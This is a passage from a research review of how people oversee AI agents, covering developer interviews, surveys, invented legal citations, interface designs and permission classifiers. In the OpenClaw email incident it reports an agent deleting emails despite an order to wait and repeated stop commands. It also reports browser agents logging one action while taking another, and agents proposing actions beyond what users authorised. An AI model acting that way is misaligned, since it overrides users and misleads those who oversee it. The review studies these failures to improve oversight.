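The analysts in Anthropic's trial rarely mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, so people's accounts of their own work can leave a lot out. But those accounts can still show what users are trying to do when they check an agent's output.

### How 17 developers describe oversight

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers. The first author conducted them in July and August 2025, and each lasted about an hour. All the developers used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 did so daily. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers and sells coding agents. The Microsoft developers belonged to separate teams, and the five from other companies described similar experiences, but Microsoft's rules and habits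 probably influenced the results.

The developers described four kinds of oversight. The first was setting limits before the agent had a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another constantly revised a file of instructions the agent reads to understand the project. Others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over what the agent did.

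Developers also plan the work with the agent, drafting and correcting a design together and dividing the job into pieces small enough to test separately. One learned to do this after an agent working alone made an important technical decision in one part of a project and a conflicting one hours later. Another writes the crucial lines of code when the agent's plan keeps missing the point. These developers treat sending a plan back as an ordinary part of design, which may help explain why Claude Code's users reject so many more plans than individual requests.

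The developers interviewed rarely watched an agent live. Most never chose to read its reasoning as it worked, and they noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that correcting an agent did not get it back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. The interviews give little support to Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users who no longer approve each step may still be watching and stepping in. However, the developers mostly gave their agents small, quick tasks, which leave less to watch than an hour-long task.

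The fourth kind of oversight, reviewing the finished code, came up most often. How closely developers reviewed code depended on what it was for. One, whose colleagues rely on knowing exactly how the code behaves, said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let an agent "just run wild" on a prototype. Developers found an agent's code slower to read than their own. When they asked for a fix, they felt they had to read everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts too. In the inspection model, each round of corrections therefore adds the effort of another check.

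The division into stages comes partly from the interviewer, who asked what developers did before, during and after the agent's work. But the answers show that a study of only approvals and finished code would miss much of what developers consider oversight.

### Four shortcuts

Dhanorkar and colleagues also identified four shortcuts that developers take when they review finished work:

- They treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did. One developer reads the plan and looks at the result, but does not care what happens in between.
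- They treat passed tests as proof that the code is correct. One has the agent run the tests and show the results, which are easier to review than the code.
- They skim the code, or the agent's summary of it, for anything that looks wrong. For large changes, one asks the agent to draw a diagram of how data moves through the program.
- They trust the agent on subjects they don't know. One used a programming library in the way the agent suggested, having never used it before.

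The researchers initially disagreed about whether these were risky shortcuts or ways of coping. They settled on coping because people who had to work fast could not practically read everything. The inspection model partly supports this, since a quick check can be worth more than a thorough one that takes too long.

But each shortcut relies on an assumption that can fail. In the experiments described earlier, browser agents logged one action and took another, and code with silent defects passed its automatic checks. One developer, who recognised the second problem, thought people could stop reading an agent's code altogether, but only if they reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them.

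Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the hardest shortcut to defend, because users then check less where they are least able to notice an error. Another developer tries to compensate by giving two agents the same prompt and trusting the result more if they agree. This helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

Nobody examined the developers' code for this study, so we don't know how many errors the shortcuts let through. Most of the developers worked at the same company as their interviewer, so they may have described mainly their better habits.

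### What the surveys ask

One of the 17 developers had released a feature written in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier. The developer said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," but admitted they were not able to judge Go code. They could still truthfully say in a survey that they had checked all of the AI's code.

The most direct survey figure on checking comes from Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. It found that 48% of developers say they always check AI-assisted code before committing it (saving it to the project's history), yet 96% do not fully trust the code to work correctly. The two figures are compatible, because a developer who distrusts the code might still skip a check on a trivial change. Sonar has a commercial reason to draw attention to the gap.

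Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked about trust instead. Its latest developer survey asked how much people "trust the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their work. The 14,304 people who responded chose from these answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
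| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

This 48% is unrelated to Sonar's 48%. People who trust output they can easily verify may verify all of it, or may feel reassured that they could. Stack Overflow reports that 87% have some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier, but the 87% includes everyone who gave a conditional answer. Only 23% trust AI for "many tasks". The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 87% in the 2025 survey were concerned about the accuracy of agents' output. So developers can appear trusting or worried depending on the question.

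Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of developers who use AI for development have it write code in areas they know, while only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems. Many therefore seem to limit the risk by choosing which tasks to give it. In the same survey, 16% said they were visiting Stack Overflow more often to check the source of an AI's answer. Our World in Data points out that the respondents are not a random sample of developers, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

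Outside programming, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 tasks they had done with generative AI. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. This matches what the interviewed developers said about unfamiliar subjects. But critical thinking covers more than checking, and participants judged for themselves how much of it they did.

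All these surveys asked people about their work, so they are a poor guide to how someone checks a restaurant booking or a personal email.

### What people say and what they do

In Sonar's survey, 48% of developers say they never skip a check, which falls between two measurements of behaviour. In the AIDev dataset, which mostly covers early 2025, a human visibly took part in reviewing only 16% of agents' pull requests. By February 2026, about 88% of merged agent-written pull requests in Agarwal and colleagues' sample had some human review. Neither measurement shows whether Sonar's respondents told the truth, because both count code changes with a visible review, while Sonar counted developers. A developer who checks 19 changes out of 20 is not among Sonar's 48%, and one who checks every change before opening a pull request may leave no record of it.

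The more serious difference is between checking and finding errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants nearly always did some extra checking but fixed only 39% of the silent defects. Suppose 48% of developers check every change, the rest check half of theirs, and all make the same number of changes. Together they would check 74% of changes and, if checking caught 39% of silent defects, would catch about 29% of those defects. Developers could answer the survey honestly and still miss most silent defects, especially as people in laboratory studies were often confident about code that was wrong.

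### An agent that did not wait

In some documented failures, users could have checked the AI's work but didn't. In others, they had no chance to check it, or an agent bypassed a review they had asked for.

The best-known bypass happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety at Meta. Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort email. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent had worked for weeks on a test inbox before Yue tried it on a real one. According to posts that Willison reproduces, Yue told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

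The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue's screenshots show a message at 6:00 p.m. asking what it was doing, followed by orders to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. The agent carried on. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limited memory, and that the instruction to wait was lost in the process. Landymore recounts in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that when Yue later asked whether the agent remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence against Yue's explanation, because the question reminded the agent of the instruction. The extent of the damage is also uncertain. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the agent's own message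 mentioned trashing or archiving "hundreds" of emails.

Yue had asked to approve each step, but the agent acted as if the task had been delegated. It never requested approval, so Yue did not carelessly approve a bad request. Yue was watching live and saw the problem within minutes, but could not stop the agent from the phone.

Yue did make one misjudgement, and called it a "rookie mistake". Weeks of success with unimportant email had made Yue overconfident about the real inbox. Under the inspection model, this error is a risk when an agent's reliability varies by task. The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the fault could not have appeared there.

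Landymore also mentions an OpenAI researcher who claims to have lost $450,000. The researcher had given an OpenClaw agent its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, and the agent gave all its tokens to a stranger who begged for money. If the story is accurate, the researcher apparently had no chance to review the payment because the agent controlled the wallet.

### Invented citations in court

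A chatbot can't file the legal brief it drafts, so the person who files it has a chance to look up every case it cites. When an invented case reaches a judge, someone has usually failed to review the draft.

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes this as the start of a long series. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since built a database of such decisions. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, when Robert (2026) reported on it in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

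Sometimes several people miss the same error, and even a judge's signature on an order does not guarantee that anyone looked up the cases. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in *Payne v. State* and sent the case back. Charlotin's entry on the case records two invented cases and two misrepresented ones, and lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI material. The penalties included a six-month ban on appearing before the Supreme Court.

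A second review can also leave errors in place. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants complained that a brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day to having revised the brief with AI without verifying its citations. Although the lawyer then knew exactly which passages were in doubt, the correction he or she filed removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

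People can also use AI text without meaning to. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who cited a case that did not exist. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer shown during an internet search. The prosecutor did not look up the case, and two High Court judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory".

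People without a lawyer miss errors in AI output partly because they lack the expertise to find them. They can check whether a cited case exists with a free tool from Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, though some may not do so. Finding out whether a real case supports the argument requires a careful reading. Hicks writes that it takes a lawyer who knows the case to notice that a brief gives up a point the client could have won.

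### Why cases cannot give a rate

Cases like these show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. The number of cases in Charlotin's database depends on how many filings people draft with AI, how many of those drafts contain invented material, how many of those errors people miss, and how many of the missed errors a court notices and writes about. The database leaves out invented cases that lawyers delete before filing.

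Even if courts had noticed every invented citation and issued 2,000 decisions about them, the database would look the same whether people had drafted 2,000 faulty filings and caught none of the errors before filing, or drafted 200,000 and caught 99% of them. Robert reports that Charlotin himself thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

A change in the count is also hard to interpret. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth had 117 by late November, a pace that would give about 200 for the quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. If that is right, drafts now contain fewer invented cases, and people may be checking them no more carefully than before.

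Part of the decline may also disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions, since the latest quarters have had the least time for late additions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025. The November total minus the 2026 cases is 944, so if the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin added about 230 older cases during 2026.

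Which agent failures become known depends partly on who they happen to and how easy the error is to detect. Yue's post about the emails had close to 10 million views by early March, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), and a speaker at a large technology conference in Barcelona stressed that the incident had happened to someone in charge of safety at Meta. An accountant who lost emails the same way might have told only a few colleagues. Anyone can prove that a cited case does not exist, but a brief that leaves out its best argument may pass for ordinary legal work, even to the client who loses because of it.

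## Interface changes tested as ways to improve review

Designers have tried to improve review by making people think before they accept an answer, making checks easier, asking for permission less often, and planting known errors to keep reviewers alert. A change works if it raises the detection rate without making people reject many more acceptable outputs. Confidence, time spent and satisfaction are poor measures of this. With the redesigned trace for browser agents, for example, people caught no more errors but were more confident when they missed one.

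### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they can see or accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 online participants, before AI chatbots were in wide use. For each photographed meal, participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing another ingredient.

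Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation at once, and some had no AI. The forcing designs delayed the suggestion in different ways:

- Participants gave their own answer first, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- Participants waited 30 seconds while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.

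| Share of questions | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to replace, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers. But people working without the AI still did much better on the same questions, so the designs undid only part of the harm from a bad suggestion.

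Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people with the forcing designs also followed good suggestions less often. When the AI was right, correct answers fell from about 72% to 67%, a rough estimate inferred from averages that each have a margin of error of several points. If the AI had been wrong 5% of the time and both effects had stayed the same size, the forcing designs would have lowered overall accuracy by about four points. They could still be worthwhile before an irreversible action, where a missed error does far more harm than a needless refusal.

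There is only weak evidence that these designs are unpopular, although some later papers describe them that way. Participants rated them as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but how much they wanted to use the system frequently fell only from 3.78 to 3.62, which could be due to chance. People who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse on the questions it got wrong, so a company that chose its interface by user ratings could pick one that leads users to miss more errors.

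Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

### Questions about an AI's plan

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions on the output of a language model. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had written for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error. The plan for analysing product reviews had a wrong step, the plan for tidying up council minutes lacked a necessary step, and the plan for summarising a news article had irrelevant steps.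 Each draft followed its plan, so the drafts for those three tasks contained the same errors.

One group had to choose a step and say what the AI had assumed in proposing it. Another had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the work, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted error.

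People who answered the assumptions question accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who answered the what-if question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The paper's abstract says the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance", but this is true only as a ranking, because the experiment does not establish that asking any of the questions is better than asking none.

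An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks makes the result harder to interpret. In that analysis, people who answered the assumptions question had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. People also did better on the faulty drafts, although they did worse on them in the unadjusted results. Both contradictions would disappear if the analysis had swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate answers.

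The people who finished in each group may also have differed. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people in rotation, but 60 finished in the control group and 45 in the assumptions group. At least a quarter of the assumptions group therefore seems to have dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more careful. But such questions may have a larger effect in ordinary work than they did in this test. Everyone in the test had to write feedback and could earn a bonus for doing it well, so even the control group had a reason to look for faults.

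The assumptions question led more people to change their rating of how ready the work was, at least before the adjustment. This doesn't show that they reviewed the work better, because someone can change a rating without finding the error. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, but those who answered it accepted more faulty drafts than any other group.

### Making checks cheaper

Forcing functions make people put in some of the effort a check requires. The alternative is to reduce that effort so that more checks are worth doing.

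Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used this idea to explain why an AI's explanations had so often failed to stop people from following its mistakes. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people could save effort only by accepting the answer unchecked. For example, reading a long explanation of an answer about a short passage can take as much effort as reading the passage.

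In five studies, 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, the AI's explanations made no difference to how often people followed wrong advice. In harder mazes, which took much more work to solve alone, people followed wrong advice less often when they were given explanations. Explanations that were easier to understand helped more, and people also followed less wrong advice when a correct answer paid more.

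These results suggest that people often decide whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefit, so a better interface can change whether they check. But a maze has a right answer that anyone can recognise, and few aids can make it as easy to check whether an agent overlooked a better hotel.

A faster check can also find fewer errors. Suppose one answer in 50 contains a serious error that would waste two hours of the user's time. A one-minute check that finds half of these errors saves 72 seconds on average, for a net gain of 12 seconds. Suppose the interface then adds a link to the passage on which the AI based its answer. Reading only that passage takes 15 seconds and finds a quarter of the errors, for a net gain of 21 seconds. A user who wants to save time will switch to the link, and the detection rate will fall from 50% to 25%. For a user who previously checked nothing, the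 same link would raise the detection rate from zero to 25%.

Tests of source links need to include errors that the linked passage does not reveal. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment with browser agents, even when the display linked each claim to evidence, people still accepted about half of the wrong answers.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting could direct people to the parts of an output that most need checking. Language models calculate a probability for each word or symbol they produce, so an interface can mark the improbable ones with almost no extra computation. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested this with 30 programmers and code from Codex, an early OpenAI model. Highlighting improbable code brought no benefit over showing the code without highlights.

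The highlights were often in the wrong places. Six other programmers had already fixed the code for each task, which showed where the errors were. In one task, the code converted numbers to base 7 and wrongly added a zero to every result. The programmers mostly removed the zero, but the highlights fell on correct words such as "if" and "return". A low probability can mean that the model had several good ways to continue, and a model can also assign a high probability to a mistake.

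This task also shows the limits of effective highlighting. Removing the zero made the code pass every test programmers could run, but the code still failed in one unusual case. A perfect highlight on the zero would have helped people fix the visible error, but might have made them less likely to look for the defect the tests missed.

Written expressions of doubt, such as the "I'm not sure" in Kim and colleagues' experiment, have done better, at least with medical questions.

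### Generated tests and previews

An agent can also write tests for its own code, so the user doesn't have to. But Wang and colleagues point out that the user then has to check those tests, and the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were not very good at that.

Tests are more useful if someone states the requirement before the agent starts. For the billing task in *Looks Fine to Me*, a user could have written beforehand that a charge followed by an equal refund must leave a balance of zero. The agent's code would then have to pass a test that the agent did not help design. This resembles the forcing design in which people answer first, and the user still has to think of refunds, but one such test can catch the same error every time the code changes.

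Wang and colleagues recommend visual previews and interactive summaries for people who can't read code. A preview makes a misplaced button easy to find, but it cannot show a security flaw. It might even make people less likely to detect such flaws if it discourages them from reading the code, as it did for some students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment.

Wang and colleagues also propose measuring how easy an agent's work is to verify by how often users judge it correctly. This is a better measure than satisfaction, but like the approval rate, it is misleading when faults are rare, because a user who accepts everything gets a nearly perfect score.

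### Predicting what the user would allow

Another way to protect people's attention is to ask them to make fewer decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied whether software could predict which personal data a user would let an agent share, so that it could answer some permission requests for them.

The researchers used invented scenarios to collect decisions from about 200 people, who imagined they were training a personal assistant. In one scenario, the user wants last year's tax filing, and a tax program asks for their social security number. For each item of data, participants could choose "always share", "share but ask next time", "don't share but ask next time" or "never share". Each person answered 20 questions, and in five of them the agent also asked for data it did not need. The researchers warned participants about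 this on every question.

People still shared too much. They agreed to share 78% of the unneeded items they mistakenly thought were necessary, and 38% of those they correctly judged unnecessary. They had no real data at stake, which may have made them more willing to share, but the opening privacy questions and repeated warnings should have made them more careful than usual.

Wu and colleagues' prediction system gave a language model the user's past decisions and details such as age and attitude to privacy. It also used the decisions of people who had made similar choices.

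| Past decisions available | Requests it decided | Match with the user's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 66.9% |
| From 1 to 4 tasks | All | 77.7% |
| From 4 to 16 tasks | All | 85.1% |
| From 4 to 16 tasks, confident predictions only | 25.9% | 94.4% |

Participants had agreed to share data in 69% of the decisions in this test, so a program that always shared data would have done slightly better than the system did without any history. The system did noticeably better with history, but even with the most history, it would still have shared about 15% of the data that users had said never to share.

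The test also counted only "always" and "never" answers. This left out more than half of the study's decisions, in which participants asked to decide again next time. Those are probably the difficult cases, where people are least sure or the answer depends most on the circumstances.

### Learning from careless approvals

The accuracy figures measure agreement with what users chose, and users often chose badly. If someone shares unneeded data 78% of the time, a system that predicts their choices perfectly will do the same. A user who approves everything without reading it is the easiest to predict, and a system that learned from that user's clicks would be 100% accurate while detecting no problems.

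A developer could reduce this danger by leaving out decisions made within a second or two, by asking users to set their preferences when they have time to think, or by scoring the system against the data each task needs. Wu and colleagues had a list of the data each task required, so they could see that people overshared, but they trained the system on people's choices.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a related danger in how agents are trained. Developers often treat users' approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents, but a tired user may approve a plan because it reads well. If the agent is rewarded for that approval, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next user's review worse. This is a hypothesis, and they don't demonstrate it in a working product.

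Prediction would also save users fewer decisions than its accuracy suggests. If the system acted only when confident, it would decide about 259 of every 1,000 requests and leave the other 741 to the user. It would get about 15 of the 259 wrong, some by sharing data and some by withholding it, and the user would not see those requests. The remaining requests should include a larger share that deserve refusal, which might help people stay alert. Wu and colleagues tested the predictions but not how well people handled the remaining requests.

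Designers can also reduce the number of requests by combining them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together, so the user can judge related actions at once. Claude Code's users do reject plans much more often than single commands, though this doesn't show that they catch more of the bad ones. Showing changes at the end suits only work that the user can undo.

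### Planting known errors

Mitchell and colleagues propose occasionally planting errors, which they call canaries, in the work of AI agents to keep the people who supervise them alert. If a reviewer misses a canary, the employer could give them a break, different work or more training. The paper cites research on a similar practice in airports, where screeners look for weapons that almost never appear. Many airports use software that occasionally adds an image of a forbidden item to the X-ray of a real bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it.

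Canaries measure detection directly, unlike the other remedies. They might also improve detection. In laboratory searches, short bursts in which targets were common and searchers received feedback improved detection but also increased false alarms.

Experimenters have planted errors to measure how well AI users review output, but not to improve their review. Anthropic used a dangerous command, for example, and Dissanayake and colleagues used faulty code. The Dissanayake experiment comes closest to testing whether planted errors and feedback improve review. Its participants fixed more silent defects after feedback on their first three tasks, but practice could explain that gain. A proper test would give planted errors and feedback to only half the participants, then compare how many other errors each half caught.

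Making errors common enough to matter could take many canaries, which are planted requests that the user should refuse. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, adding 10 canaries raises the share of requests to refuse from 1% to only about 2%. Raising it to 10% would take 100 canaries. The user would then have 100 more prompts to review, which would take about eight minutes at five seconds each.

Planted errors must also be harmless if the user misses them, as they were in Anthropic's test. An email assistant, for example, would have to block any message that still contained a planted wrong date, and users might then assume that it would always catch the errors they missed. The errors would also have to vary, since practice with one kind may not help people find another.

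### Other proposals for supporting reviewers

Canaries are one of several proposals that Mitchell and colleagues drew from research in other settings and did not test on users of AI agents. Some of these proposals would apply cognitive forcing to agents. One is to have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, as in one of Buçinca and colleagues' designs. Another is to ask users questions at important moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" For this they cite an experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, in which a similar question did not perform significantly better than no question.

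Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for signs that reviewers are tiring. A company could check whether people spend less time on each request while approving just as many, whether they disagree with the agent less often, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are easy to collect but hard to interpret, since people also disagree less with an agent that has improved. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that the company times approvals can wait before clicking.

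Other proposals would change the reviewer's job more than the interface. Employers could rotate reviewers, enforce breaks and have people regularly do the work without AI so that they keep the skills needed to judge its output. They could also stop rewarding reviewers for how much work they approve, and assign reviews to people who do not benefit from approval. All of these measures take staff time that companies may have hoped an agent would save.

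One proposal would take some of the checking away from the user. An auditor could compare an agent's summary with the raw record of its actions, which might have exposed the pizza order that the agent's log misreported. A company could also test whether an agent admits failure, for instance by asking it to summarise a file deleted for the test, since any summary it returned would be invented.

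## How much safety end-user review can provide

A company that counts its users as a safeguard assumes that they will see each harmful action, understand it, have the time and a reason to object, and be able to stop it. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the action goes ahead.

### Four premises

Suppose each premise holds in 90% of the cases in which the earlier ones hold. Users then stop about 66% of harmful actions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If one premise holds only 20% of the time, the figure drops to about 15%, and perfecting the other three would raise it to no more than 20%. The weakest premise therefore sets the limit, and it differs between arrangements:

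| Arrangement | Sees the action in time | Understands it | Has time and reason to object | Can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command interface | Yes | Usually | Usually | Yes, by not doing it |
| Suggestion interface | Yes, except for omissions | Depends on expertise | Often weak | Yes |
| Step approval | Only if the step triggers a request | Depends on expertise | Weakens as requests repeat | Yes, but earlier steps stand |
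| Delegation | Often not | Depends on the trace | Weak if the user is doing something else | Only while watching |

A suggestion interface largely satisfies the first and last premises. But most of the physicians using the simulated inbox missed the errors, even though they could have corrected every faulty draft.

With step approval, the third premise is the most likely to fail. The user can refuse a dangerous command with one click, but it arrives among dozens of harmless ones while the user is trying to get something else done. The second premise may fail too if the user can't read shell commands.

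Delegation often makes the first premise false. It can also make the fourth false, as when Summer Yue watched OpenClaw delete emails but could not stop it from a phone.

Delegation is also becoming the usual starting point for programmers. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. If auto mode's classifier wrongly allows an action, the action normally runs without anyone approving it.

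### Seeing an action and approving it anyway

One experiment tested the third premise while the others largely held. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond the tasks, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Requests described each action in plain language, and participants could refuse with a click.

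Participants in one group decided whether to allow each action. In the second group, an automated reviewer allowed eight actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

| | Decided on everything | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
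| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The automated reviewer identified every excessive action, and participants then approved nearly half of them. They had fewer requests to answer than the first group and spent longer on each, about 12 seconds instead of 8, but did not block more. The small difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

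Not every approval was a mistake, because Yan counted an action as excessive if the task did not call for it, even if the participant welcomed it. Most participants approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, for example, and many people might be glad of one. But in the group with rules, participants also approved 24 of the 56 requests for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They had no real money or data at stake, which may have made them more permissive.

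Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference between the groups. A company therefore can't use its customers' feeling of control as evidence that they are protected.

### Adding a person to an automated reviewer

A developer might accept that users miss a lot and still count them as a second layer behind an automated reviewer. Anthropic's permission experiment allows a rough estimate of what that layer adds, because testers and the classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands:

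| Who has to object | Commands stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tester | 143 | 13.6% |
| The classifier | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either one, if their misses were independent | About 953 | 90.5% |
| Either one, as observed | 943 | 89.6% |
| Both | 137 | 13.0% |

The classifier let 116 commands through. Testers caught 13.6% of all the commands, and at that rate they would have caught about 16 of these. They caught six, which raised the total share caught by 0.6 percentage points.

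A developer can't simply multiply two reviewers' miss rates, because the chance that both miss a command is the chance that the first misses it times the chance that the second misses it given that the first has.

A second reviewer is more likely to miss a dangerous command that the first missed if both find the same commands difficult. Suppose half of all dangerous commands are obvious and half are obscure, and two reviewers each catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each catches 50% overall, so multiplying their miss rates would give a combined catch rate of 75%. Together they would actually catch 99% of the obvious commands and 19% of the obscure ones, or 59% overall.

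The 89.6% is only indicative, because it combines results from two separate tests, and nobody tested the person and the classifier together. A person working behind a classifier might stay alert because fewer requests arrive, or might relax because something else has already checked them. Anthropic also does not say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, one or two obscure ones could account for much of the overlap.

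Even a small gain could justify a second layer if it took little time, but this one would require a lot of reading. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, the 1,053 dangerous commands would be mixed in with about a million harmless ones. At five seconds per request, people would spend about 1,460 hours reading to catch six more dangerous commands, or roughly 240 hours for each.

The order of the layers matters even more. In auto mode, the classifier can block an action without the user's agreement. If it could only flag actions for the user, an action would be stopped only when the classifier flagged it and the user rejected it. At the testers' rates, protection would fall from 89% to 13%. The 13% is probably too low, since a warning would make some people look harder. But participants in Yan's experiment still approved 46% of the excessive actions that the automated reviewer passed to them.

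Passing more requests to the user can also reduce protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model of a reviewer who tires, not human participants. The testers' results can illustrate the argument if repetition caused the whole decline in their detection. Suppose an agent attempts five dangerous actions a day. A selective filter passes on 20 requests a day, including four of the dangerous ones, and the user catches 17% of those, or 68 over 100 days. A cautious filter passes on 200 requests a day, including all five dangerous ones, but the tired user catches only 5% of those, or 25 over 100 days.

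According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that approval fatigue was a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued for referring only high-impact or uncertain actions to people.

### What users know that a classifier doesn't

The best argument for involving users is that they know what they want. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Many of the tasks were ambiguous. In one, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the automated reviewer approved.

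Across the three products, agents proposed 143 actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. In 132 cases, the rule against the action appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules, such as a limit to the user's own files, and submitted the same actions again:

| Product | Forbidden actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
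|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The Claude Code figures for forbidden actions come from only 24 actions, but all three products improved on both measures. When the agents repeated 384 tasks with the rules in place, they proposed no forbidden actions, so a sentence from the user at the start did more than a reviewer could do later.

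However, the researchers took these rules from the answer key. A real user has to realise that someone else's files might be in the folder. Users may also avoid setting firm rules. Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. For private information, "never" would have blocked every excessive action without interfering with the tasks, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". Their protection then depended on answering another series of prompts in line with what they wanted.

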